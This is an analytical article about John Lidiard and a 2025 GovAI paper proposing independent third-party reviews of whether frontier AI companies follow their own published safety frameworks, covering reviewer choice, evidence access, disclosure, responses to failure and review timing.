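# John Lidiard on third-party compliance reviews of frontier AI safety frameworks

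## John Lidiard and the idea of a compliance review

In a third-party compliance review, an independent outside organisation checks whether a company does what an internal policy, a standard or a law requires. Such reviews are common in banking, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., May 2025) proposes them for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It addresses how people outside such a company, and most of the people inside it, can know whether the company keeps its own safety promises. John Lidiard, a policy researcher then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, is the fourth of the paper's fourteen authors.

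### Safety frameworks and who can see behind them

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many of the companies that build them publish a safety framework, their own policy for keeping severe risks from those systems at an acceptable level. Most of these risks are catastrophic, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By May 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The count was still twelve that December, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

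A typical framework covers how the company will look for risks, which model abilities would count as dangerous, what safeguards it will then apply, when it would pause, and who decides. Much of this is conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain protections work.

Anyone can read a company's safety framework, but hardly anyone can see whether the company ran its tests on time, or whether the person with the power to stop a release ever saw the results. Homewood and colleagues call this an information asymmetry between the people who carry out the framework and essentially everyone else. The second group includes customers, governments, rival AI companies and the public, but also the company's own senior managers, its board, and employees who work on something else.

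### Lidiard and the paper

Lidiard came to the subject from government. According to his GovAI staff profile, *John Lidiard*, he was a senior policy adviser on digital technology in the UK government and helped deliver misuse evaluations for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. Misuse evaluations test how far a model would help someone who wants to do harm. He studied English at Oxford and took a master's degree in international security at King's College London. At GovAI he worked on UK AI policy. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him among eleven research scholars who joined that year and describes their posts as one-year visiting positions. A 2026 version of GovAI's *Team* page does not include him, which fits a one-year post.

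Six of the paper's fourteen authors were at GovAI, and the others came from places such as METR, the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Harvard, and the Institute for Law & AI. Aidan Homewood is the first and corresponding author, and his GovAI profile lists safety frameworks and outside assurance as his interests. The paper contains no statement of who wrote which part, and Lidiard appears to have made no public statement of his own on compliance reviews. Nobody can therefore separate his view from the group's, and the arguments have to be attributed to all fourteen.

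Several scholars had recommended compliance reviews before Homewood and colleagues did, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning them, and GovAI had held a closed reception in Paris in February 2025 on what third parties could do for safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues found that guidance on how to carry out a review was missing, so they work through six choices: who reviews, what evidence the reviewer sees, how the reviewer turns a written promise into something checkable, what the company publishes, what the company does if it fails the review, and how often reviews happen.

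### What a compliance review is

The authors define a third-party compliance review as an assessment by an independent outside party of whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper covers only reviews that companies choose to have, though the authors think their analysis may also apply to reviews required by law.

Suppose a company commits to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to hold back any model that crosses a stated threshold until its safeguards are ready. A compliance reviewer would check whether the company ran the test before release, compared the result with the threshold, and held the model back if required.

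An evaluation firm, by contrast, runs tests to establish facts about the model. A compliance reviewer might use the results as evidence, but a company can skip every step it promised and still build a harmless model, or follow its procedure exactly and still build a dangerous one.

An adequacy reviewer would judge whether the same commitment is any good. They would ask whether the test is sensitive enough to catch the danger, whether the threshold is low enough, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. Homewood and colleagues define an adequacy review as covering both the framework and the way the company implements it, so reading the published document would not be enough.

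The difference between a review and an audit is partly a matter of convention. "Compliance review" usually refers to voluntary standards, often ones an organisation has set for itself, while "compliance audit" typically refers to legal duties. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires certain online platforms and search engines to undergo independent compliance audits. Audits also tend to follow more formal and standardised procedures and to give a higher level of assurance, meaning justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves. Not everyone follows this usage. Brundage (2026), written with a large group of co-authors, uses "frontier AI auditing" for checks on both companies' claims and their practices, although Miles Brundage is also one of the 2025 paper's fourteen authors.

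An internal review can use the same records to answer the same questions. The only difference is that the reviewers, though an independent team, are employed by the company.

### The company that obeys a weak framework

A company can comply fully with an inadequate framework. For example, a framework might only commit a company to "consider" the risk of biological misuse once a year and write a memo. If the company does both, the reviewer finds full compliance. A rival that promised monthly testing against strict thresholds but missed two months out of twelve fails the review, even though it may well be the safer company.

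So a pass cannot be used to rank companies by safety. And if clean results bring a company credit, the easiest way to get them is to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. Homewood and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that subjective commitments could set a low bar for certifying a company as safe, and that reviewing very vague ones could become box-ticking. Their remedy is mostly better drafting, with firm conditions in place of optional clauses, which helps with vagueness but not with commitments that are clear and too weak.

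Compliance still matters, because an excellent framework that nobody follows protects no one. It is also easier to judge than adequacy in one respect, because the company has already accepted the standard by writing it. There is much less agreement about what the standard for adequacy should be, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that frameworks will inevitably have shortcomings because risk-management standards for AI are immature. Starting with compliance therefore seems defensible, provided that somebody else takes up adequacy.

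Lidiard was apparently going to write about adequacy reviews. The paper sets them aside with a reference to "Lidiard et al., forthcoming", the only place where his name is attached to a distinct part of the subject. The bibliography has no entry for the work, so even its title is not public. GovAI's annual report does not list it among the outputs for 2025, and it does not seem to have come out since.

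In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett (also the last author of the compliance paper) and Markus Anderljung argued for grading the frameworks themselves. Grading could expose gaps, and public grades could push companies to compete on quality. It would also give outsiders practice at a skill that regulators may need if laws come to depend on whether a framework is adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attempts such grading, with a full set of criteria and scores. But grading a published document leaves out half of the compliance paper's definition of a review, which is how the company implements what it wrote.

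### More compliance

Homewood and colleagues claim three benefits for a company that commissions a review: it will comply more, outsiders will have better grounds to trust it, and so will its own board and staff. The first claim matters most for safety, and it has several steps:

1. People who expect somebody to check their work do it better.
2. An outsider notices lapses that insiders overlook, and staff may tell the outsider things that they have kept from senior management.
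3. The company mends the lapses that it learns about.
4. A company that follows its framework keeps the risks at an acceptable level.

The evidence is mainly for the first step, and it comes from other fields. The paper cites a 2005 study by Neidermeyer and Neidermeyer, reporting that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Further studies, from accounting and workplace safety, support the idea that checks make people more accountable to peers, managers and auditors. This is decent support for a general human tendency, but it is harder to say how far it carries over to an AI company. In cases of misreporting, there is normally a correct report, and the employee knows what it is. A researcher who has promised to "solicit feedback" on a capabilities report has no such clear standard, and may sincerely believe that two emails were enough. The effect is probably strongest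 for precise commitments and weaker for vaguer ones.

The claim that staff will open up to a reviewer is shakier. The paper bases it on a 2005 article by Tynan about psychological safety and upward communication, meaning what people tell their superiors. Applying that to a visiting stranger takes a further inference. The paper also treats self-censorship as one of the main difficulties with reviews, since employees may fear retaliation or a breach of their confidentiality agreements. It even cites the same 2021 experiment on audits and misreporting for both greater accountability to auditors and fear of speaking up. Both effects can occur in the same workforce, and which is stronger probably depends on how the company handles the interviews.

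Whether the lapses get fixed depends on what the company has committed to do about a bad result. The last step also assumes that the framework is adequate, and for the company with the annual memo, more compliance only means more reliable memos.

### Assurance for outsiders and insiders

The argument about outsiders is that people who cannot see into a company have reason to discount what it says about itself, including the findings of its internal teams, and are more likely to believe an independent reviewer. The source cited for the claim about independent reviewers is a 2012 article by Öhman and colleagues on the usefulness of audits from the audited client's point of view. This is only indirect evidence of what outsiders think, though the claim is a modest one.

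The obvious audience for published results includes governments, the public, customers who send sensitive data through a model, and developers who build products on one. Competitors are a more interesting audience because some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by comparison with what their rivals have already released. A company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has an excuse to do the same, and credible evidence that they are keeping their safeguards would weaken that excuse. Published results could therefore reduce some of the competitive pressure to release untested models.

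This seems right, but only when a review finds that the company complied. A published finding that a leading company had ignored its own framework would give every competitor that same excuse, now supported by a reviewer. GovAI researchers, including four of the compliance paper's authors, raised a related worry in separate work on companies that may lower their own safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Perhaps the threat of exposure would make enough companies comply that the good findings would outweigh the bad. The authors do not argue this, and there is no record of published reviews to test it against.

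The reviewer or the company gives directors and senior management a detailed report on where practice has drifted from policy. Special governing bodies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, could receive a similar report. Ordinary employees could read a lightly redacted version under a non-disclosure agreement, which carries less risk than publication. The authors cite no study to show that boards act on such reports. But this claim needs less support than the others, since it is only that the information should reach people who have the authority to use it and don't currently receive it.

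### Why not do it in-house?

A company could instead review its own compliance. Internal reviewers know the organisation better and can check more often, and confidential information stays inside the company. Homewood and colleagues accept most of this, but they doubt that an internal team can match a third party's independence or its experience of managing risk in other industries. They conclude that the two kinds of review complement each other, and suggest that the internal team go first and fix the problems it can find, so that the external review takes less time and money.

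The strength of that conclusion depends on which benefit one cares about. The research on people who expect an audit does not clearly favour an external auditor, so an internal team might achieve much of the gain in compliance. An internal team could also inform the board, if it reports there directly and not to the managers whose work it checks. The case for a third party is strongest when the aim is to reassure a government or a rival, since neither has reason to trust the company's own employees. The authors concede that third-party reviews may cost too much for smaller AI companies, and a company that can afford only one kind of review has to treat the two as substitutes, even if they are not substitutes in principle.

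Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe that external evaluations and safety frameworks have multiplied, but few people have asked how a frontier developer should organise assurance internally. They discuss how to design an internal audit function and the trade-offs that determine whether it works.

The other alternative in the paper is a compliance management system, the permanent arrangements a company uses to keep to its own rules. It includes dedicated staff (Anthropic's framework has a Responsible Scaling Officer), training, a hotline for reports, disciplinary measures, and regular monitoring. The authors argue that such a system and third-party reviews are complements, which is nearly true by definition because monitoring can include those reviews. A company with no such system could also commission a review first, learn where its practice falls short of its framework, and then hire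 people to build the system.

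## Who reviews, what they see and how they judge compliance

Homewood and colleagues consider six kinds of firm that could act as the reviewer and rate each on five criteria. The ratings are their own judgements, each explained in a line or so.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviewing | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
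| Evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

### Choosing a reviewer

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rate high on everything except AI expertise. In 2017 they audited every company in the S&P 500, and they already carry out compliance audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Each has a responsible AI team, but those teams do not usually work on frontier systems. They may also not want the job, since a dozen or so potential clients is a small market for firms of that size and a mistake could damage their reputation.

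Evaluation firms, such as METR and Apollo Research, know the models and the risks, and AI companies have already given them access. But according to Lidiard and his co-authors, they have never carried out a compliance review. They are also small. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

The other four types have narrower uses. Consulting firms offer much the same as the Big Four but lack their experience with compliance reviews. AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, are good at turning abstract policies into working procedures, but their usual clients are businesses that use AI, which need less security than the companies that build it. Security audit firms can handle secrets but know little about frontier AI. Mandiant, one of the paper's examples, belongs to Google, so it could hardly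 be considered an independent reviewer of Google DeepMind. Law firms are skilled at interviewing, and in many jurisdictions attorney-client privilege can protect what they find. A company may like that protection, but it also makes a bad finding easier to keep private.

Because only the evaluation firms rate high on AI expertise and only the Big Four rate high on compliance reviewing, there is a case for a hybrid review, in which two or more firms work together. The company could hire the firms separately, as a consortium, or through one firm that subcontracts the others. Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages, and for all but the cheapest they favour a Big Four firm with specialist subcontractors, partly because the Big Four already work this way on other audits.

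Hybrids cost more to set up, employees may not know which firm does what, and it can be unclear who is responsible for the result. Subcontracting seems the best solution to that last problem, because one firm is responsible for the whole review. Brundage and colleagues also want a lead auditor to take responsibility for everything, and they cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. But an accountant who signs a finding about a biological weapons test may have to take the evaluation firm's word for most of it.

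### Reviewers who want to keep the client

The company chooses the reviewer and pays it, so a reviewer who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues think this pressure is strong in concentrated markets, and perhaps stronger for small reviewing firms, since a single large client can provide much of their income. A reviewer that also sells the company consulting or model evaluations has even more income at stake.

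The danger is what the paper calls a false positive, where the reviewer passes a company that should have failed and gives its board and the public a false sense of security. A false negative brings a compliant company undeserved bad publicity. The paper argues that companies look for reputable auditors, which gives auditors a reason to protect their reputations. That incentive works only if somebody eventually discovers the bad reviews. Outsiders who could not see into the company before the review will often be no better placed to catch the reviewer's mistake afterwards.

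The authors propose three safeguards. The company should give the reviewer enough information, or at least admit where it has not. It should make sure the reviewer has enough expertise and resources, using several firms if necessary. It should also choose a reviewer that sells it no other services.

The third safeguard conflicts with the authors' advice on hybrids. They name model evaluations as one of the services that create a conflict of interest, yet they count evaluation firms' existing relationships with AI companies as an advantage. To follow both pieces of advice, a company would need an evaluation firm that knows frontier models well but does not test that company's models for a fee, and few such firms exist. The rule would also exclude any Big Four firm that does consulting for the company. Making the evaluation firm a subcontractor helps a little because another firm then reaches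 the verdict, but that verdict still depends on the evaluation firm's advice.

The rule also covers only services that the company pays for, but an evaluator that charges nothing can feel pressure too. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need companies to keep giving them access to new models, which may put them under implicit pressure to avoid unwelcome findings.

METR, which the paper suggests as a reviewer, employs one of the paper's authors, Michael Chen. The paper raises the conflict of interest itself and rates evaluation firms low on compliance reviewing, but the connection is still relevant to the recommendation that such firms take part.

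Brundage and colleagues go further on independence. They want public registers of auditors' financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but it may have to be higher for frontier AI because there are so few companies. They would also like to stop audited companies from paying auditors directly. Insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay instead. They do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well any of them works, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

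### Four tiers of access

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four tiers. The company that promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release can again serve as an example.

**Structural** sources describe how the company intends to govern itself. They include organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management and interviews with senior executives. A reviewer could learn from them who is responsible for the test and whether the board has discussed it. These sources are easy to provide and pose little security risk, but they cannot show whether practice has departed from policy.

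**Procedural** sources are the process documents, internal reports, request tickets and approval emails that show how the company puts its policies into effect. The reviewer might find the test report and an email approving the release two days later. This is much better evidence, but it covers only what people wrote down. Staff who know a reviewer will read their tickets may also move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

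**Operational** sources cover the daily work. The reviewer interviews ordinary staff, sits in on meetings, reads message threads, or does a walkthrough (following a process from beginning to end). They might discover that the manager who approved the release never opened the report. This work takes a lot of employees' time and depends on their willingness to speak.

**Technical** sources come from the models and the systems around them. They include evaluation results, system logs, monitoring dashboards and tests that the reviewer runs. Logs could show that the company tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. The reviewer may lack the skill or computing power to use such evidence. The deepest access would be to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and would require better privacy-preserving technology than existed at the time of the paper.

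A higher tier does not always mean more confidential information. Ordinary access to a model through its public interface counts as technical, and the authors rate internal message threads as just as confidential as evaluation results. A compliance reviewer could settle most questions about the biological weapons test with emails, interviews and a few logs. Compliance reviewers can usually do without access to the model weights, which would be the most damaging thing to leak and would matter more in an adequacy review.

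### The risk of leaks

A reviewer with wide access learns information that others would like to have, including release dates, weaknesses in the company's security, and the unwritten know-how that goes into building a model. A dishonest reviewer could misuse this information, and a careless one could store it where an attacker might find it.

As evidence of the risk, Homewood and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Benaroch that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. According to Mishra's *Managing Cyber Risk*, companies in the Russell 3000, a US share index, reported almost 700 cyber incidents in the two years to January 2024, and a third of them involved a supplier or other third party. That is nearly as many third-party incidents in two years as Benaroch found in two decades, although the two counts may define an incident differently.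 Both counts cover many kinds of third party, so neither measures how often a reviewer was at fault.

The paper's one detailed example is meant to fill that gap, but it appears to be wrong. The paper says an insider at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to get at the bank Capital One's data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the case, gave a different account in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025). It described the hacker as a former Amazon engineer who began attacking the cloud service's customers more than two years after leaving the company. She used a script to scan millions of public internet addresses for weaknesses, and she took personal information on 98 million Americans from Capital One alone. Prosecutors likewise described a tool she built to look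 for misconfigured accounts, in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. Neither the court's account nor the prosecutors' involves a compliance review.

Without that example, the paper has no documented case of a reviewer exploiting what they saw. The risk is still plausible, though the authors call such an event unlikely. If anything, the Capital One case supports another of their arguments, that reviews can improve security by finding faults before an attacker does. They note that Anthropic already holds an outside certificate for information security and that OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls.

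The protections they propose are standard in other sensitive industries. The company can vet reviewers much as it vets new staff, and give each one only the files needed for their part of the work. It can also keep an audit trail of the documents each reviewer opens. The most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room, where staff check them in and out and escort visitors. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving auditors monitored devices and using "clean teams", which see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

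Some of these protections also give the company power over the review. The audit trail could show managers what the reviewer suspects. A company could also hide a lapse by being selective about what it shares, which is the first measure Homewood and colleagues mention. Brundage and colleagues offer a partial answer, borrowed from accounting standards, that the auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. In the biological weapons example, a company that would not produce the test report could not expect to pass.

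### Turning a promise into something checkable

The simplest way to judge compliance is to grade each commitment in the framework as written. The grade could be pass or fail, a degree of compliance, or a degree of confidence that the company complied. This is cheap, and outsiders can easily match the results to the published framework. But many commitments are too vague to grade. Anthropic's framework, for example, provided that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so Anthropic would comply whether or not it asked anyone. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, as "speculative". If a threshold can change through an unspecified process, a reviewer may be unable to tell which version applied when a model was released.

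The authors recommend firmer if-then commitments, which state a condition and what the company will do when it is met. For example, Anthropic could specify when it must consult experts. A hypothetical commitment might say that if a model scores within ten points of the threshold, two outside biologists will examine the results before anyone approves the release. A reviewer could then check the score, the biologists' names and the dates.

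This would work well for procedures. It is harder to apply to a promise that safeguards will be "sufficient", because someone has to judge what is sufficient, and better drafting can only move that judgement elsewhere. Redrafting also doesn't help a reviewer who has to work with the current text this year. Homewood and colleagues suggest that this reviewer could report that they cannot determine compliance, and list the commitments that need more detail. That is honest, but a company whose framework is mostly vague would then get a report with few findings of compliance or non-compliance. The problem remained in 2026, when Brundage and colleagues wrote that companies had often not made claims specific enough for outsiders to verify.

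A **control framework** puts the missing detail in a separate document. The company, or a firm that it hires, turns each commitment into objectives, and each objective into controls that a reviewer can check. The paper's mock example concerns a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The objective is to keep the safety case accurate after the company deploys the model. It has five controls, each with a yes or no answer:

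- Two team members act as safety-case monitors.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- The team reviews its threat model, its account of who might cause harm and how, every quarter.
- The team holds a meeting about the safety case after each release.

A reviewer could settle most of these in an afternoon by asking for the monitors' names, reading the protocol, looking at the feedback system, and comparing the dates of the reviews and meetings with the release calendar. But they would need more than structural sources, and the authors warn that a control framework may be inappropriate for a review limited to them.

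The controls are much easier to check than the objective, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that the objective is met. A company could meet all five with a safety case that has been wrong for months, because none of the controls requires anyone to correct it. The example also leaves open whether meeting four of the five would be enough.

In the paper's procedure, the reviewer tests a random sample of controls for each objective. The paper does not work out how much this could miss. Suppose an objective has five controls, the company has skipped one of them, the quarterly threat-model review, and the reviewer tests three. Four of the ten possible samples leave out the skipped control, so the reviewer misses the gap 40% of the time. If ten objectives each had one such gap, the reviewer would find about six of them and would almost certainly realise that the company was careless. Sampling is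 therefore fairly good at revealing general carelessness but poor at catching a single lapse, which may be what matters when the risk is catastrophic. With only five controls, the reviewer might as well check them all. Sampling makes more sense for records that pile up, such as the notes of forty post-release meetings.

Who writes the controls also matters. A company that drafts its own can choose ones it already passes. If it hires a firm to draft them and then to review compliance, that firm will be checking its own work and will have sold the company another service. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria, which would deal with the first problem but make the review less predictable for the company. Homewood and colleagues worry more about cost and about controls too rigid for the company to adapt to new risks.

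A **process maturity framework** rates a company's processes on a scale instead of giving a yes or no answer. The paper applies a five-level scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, to a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capability thresholds. At the first level, the company does little or no forecasting. By the third, it consistently follows a fully described process, and management uses the forecasts to make decisions about preparedness. The fifth requires forecasts as accurate as those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The company sets a target level for each process in advance, often the third, and complies if it reaches that target.

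Such a scale can show a company which part of a process to improve. But it takes a lot of work to create, and the authors conclude that it is probably more than a compliance review needs, since the company has to define several levels when only one of them marks compliance. The higher levels measure how good the forecasting is, which is closer to the subject of an adequacy review.

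## What is disclosed and what follows from a failed review

Suppose a reviewer finds that a company released a model two weeks before finishing the biological weapons test its framework requires. The board and senior management would normally get a detailed report. Homewood and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure to everyone outside the company.

The company can disclose nothing. Outsiders then don't know that there was a review, let alone that a test was late. Managers and employees have less to fear and may cooperate more, and attackers don't learn which firm is holding the company's documents. But outsiders get no assurance, which removes much of the point of hiring a third party.

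An AI company can announce that a review took place, perhaps with the overall result. Technology companies similarly advertise that they meet a security standard such as ISO 27001, but show the audit report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Lidiard and his co-authors think that announcing a review gives outsiders minimal assurance and may leave the company with little incentive to fix anything. Without the result, the announcement gives less assurance than a security certificate, because a company can truthfully announce a review that it failed, while a certificate at least means that the company met the standard.

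A **summary report** gives the public the main findings, which might include a missed testing deadline. This puts more pressure on the company to improve and lets other companies learn from its mistakes. It can also damage the company's reputation, and readers may wonder what the summary leaves out.

A detailed report covers the review process, the findings and the planned follow-up, with confidential passages redacted. Readers could learn, for example, which model the company tested late and what it will change. This level of disclosure creates the strongest incentive to comply, but companies may resist publishing so much, and internal approval could take a long time.

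A company can also publish a summary and give a fuller version to enterprise customers, industry bodies and governments under confidentiality agreements. Governments already have secure systems for such material, and Lidiard and his co-authors suggest that governments could vouch for the reliability of reviews whose details stay private, much as they do with bank examinations. The public would then have to trust the government's word, which is better than having to trust the company's. But a company may become more guarded if it expects a regulator to read the report.

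### Cherry-picking

If the company writes the summary, it can call the late test a scheduling issue or leave it out. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write the summary, as often happens in finance, and also write, or at least sign, any detailed report. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish its own summary if the auditor attests that it is fair, and would send disputes over redactions to arbitration. They also want the report to state what the auditor excluded and why, including any refusal of access.

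METR has tried versions of this in risk reviews, which are not compliance reviews but raise the same problem. METR (2025) saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and told the public that the redactions were justified on balance, so readers who could not see the missing text could at least rely on a reviewer who had. METR (2026) did the same kind of check on the report for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, using four criteria that included the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them.

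METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had looser terms. Participating companies could redact any non-public information about themselves or withdraw partway through, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. However, it sent the companies the draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

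A signature does not stop a company from withholding a report. A company that waits for the result before deciding how much to disclose can publish a full summary after a good year and a bare statement after a bad one. The obvious remedy is to commit to a level of disclosure before the review starts, so that outsiders could learn something from a missing report.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer that redacts a document the law makes it publish must describe and justify the redaction, as far as the concern behind it permits, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require companies to publish reports of voluntary compliance reviews, but a company could follow the same rule when redacting them.

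### What staff will tell a reviewer

All of this assumes the reviewer found out about the late test. The engineer who knows about it may fear retaliation or a breach of confidentiality, and may also doubt that speaking up would change anything. Pay matters too, since a successful release or higher company valuation can reward everyone at once. Homewood and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment with internal auditors by Balafoutas and colleagues as evidence that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share the reward.

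Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent. If a review shows that a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond properly, a court might later treat that as evidence of negligence. The paper mentions this as a general risk, but California has since made it more specific. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of less than 0.2% of revenue is unlikely to deter a company, but an official finding that it broke the law might. A reviewer's report of noncompliance would be useful to the state's Attorney General, who alone can bring such a case.

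The paper's remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover. These seem sensible, though anonymity is hard to preserve when only four people worked on the test. The paper also suggests bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance, which could easily backfire. An engineer whose bonus depends on a clean review has another reason not to mention the late test, and if the whole team shares the bonus, the experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues suggests the team may keep quiet together.

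Senate Bill 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a serious danger or a violation of the act. This protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to outside reviewers. The larger developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. A company that wants its staff to speak freely to a reviewer would probably have to promise them equivalent protection itself.

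Wider disclosure could make staff even less open with reviewers. The nuclear industry has long used this argument to keep reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) private. Nuclear operators founded WANO after the Chernobyl accident, and teams of their experienced staff review one another's plants. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporozhie plant, explained in Nuclear Engineering International that employees might tell reviewers less if their exchanges became public. The written report therefore goes only to the host utility and WANO's regional centres. WANO also gives each plant a confidential safety rating intended for chief executives, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

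But the same industry also has a more open model, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams to review operational safety at the request of governments. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, only the agency, the utility and the regulator get the report at first. After 90 days the restriction lifts unless the host country objects, and many plants put the report on their own websites. The IAEA's teams also rely on interviews with staff, so publication evidently doesn't make such reviews impossible. It might still make them less candid, but neither organisation's account compares the two approaches.

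WANO's secrecy is also easier to defend because nuclear plants answer to government regulators as well. The public loses more from secrecy when a voluntary review is the main outside check. A reasonable compromise for AI companies would be to publish the reviewer's findings but keep the sources confidential. This would ease fear of retaliation but do little to reduce legal exposure, which starts when the reviewer writes the finding down.

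### What the company does about a failure

The company can carry on as before, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. These might include training a model, using it internally, releasing it to the public, or publishing its weights.

Carrying on after a failed review causes the least disruption, and the authors think it may appeal to a company having its first review. But it gives the company little reason to fix what the reviewer found. Requiring compliance in every area creates the strongest incentive, but the company might then delay a release because a team had skipped one meeting. Staff who have been through that may oppose the next review. Delaying a release also creates pressure to make a quick, superficial fix.

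Delaying only for findings in key areas is a natural compromise, as long as someone sensible chooses the areas. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company name these areas before the review, along with the actions it would delay. Their example of a key area is the process for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold, which would cover the late biological weapons test. But they also allow the company to act only on the findings it agrees with, so a company under pressure to release could avoid a delay by disagreeing with the finding that would cause it.

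Nuclear operators have a stricter version of this arrangement. The New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a WANO-sponsored guideline, covers reviews of new reactors before they start up. The review team identifies any gap that would be a discernible threat to nuclear safety, and the operator should close it before loading fuel or before the first chain reaction, depending on the gap. Smaller gaps don't delay startup. The plant's managers can challenge the facts, but the reviewers judge which gaps are serious. AI companies could divide responsibilities the same way, though perhaps not on the same timetable, since an operator requests its review 18 to 24 months in advance.

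### When reviews happen

Ad hoc reviews have no fixed schedule. They suit a company that is still learning the process, but they also let the company wait until its compliance looks good, and outsiders cannot be confident that another review will follow.

**Regular** reviews, usually annual, remove that choice. But employees know when the reviewer is coming and may behave better for a few weeks. This matters less if the reviewer reads a whole year of emails and logs than if they mostly watch people work. A company could also release several models between two annual reviews.

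**Event-based** reviews follow a trigger, such as a planned release or a serious incident. If staff follow the rules more carefully just before a release, that helps, because compliance matters most then. A review before a release can also still delay it. An annual review might discover the late test eight months after the release, when the company can at most restrict the model or delay the next one. But companies will dislike reviews that can postpone a launch, and problems may go unnoticed when a long time passes without a trigger.

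Brundage and colleagues would combine the approaches. They want automated monitoring of things that change from day to day, reviews after major changes, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A conclusion would lapse when its key assumptions no longer held, for example because the company had changed the model. They admit there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

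### Three packages

Homewood and colleagues combine their preferred options into three packages.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| What evidence? | Structural | Structural, procedural and staff interviews | All four tiers |
| How to judge compliance? | Framework as written | Light control framework | Full control framework |
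| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | Public gets the overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | Public gets a summary; key stakeholders get detailed results |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay | Delay until a few key areas comply | Delay until a broader set of key areas comply |
| When? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The main argument for the cheaper packages is the expense of a review, which includes the reviewer's fees and the time of senior managers, employees who give interviews, and lawyers who check what information leaves the company. Some of these costs are the same however narrow the review is, so they burden small companies most. The paper gives no figures. To keep costs down, it suggests appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving the lawyers early, and holding a structured kick-off meeting.

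Companies can mix the packages, but some choices depend on others. An evaluation firm adds little if the reviewer sees only structural sources, because a Big Four firm can read board minutes without help. A company that eventually wants a full control framework should probably start with a light one and build on it. Although the paper doesn't make this connection, delay also depends on disclosure, because a promise to hold back a release reassures outsiders only if they know about the promise and learn whether the company failed the review.

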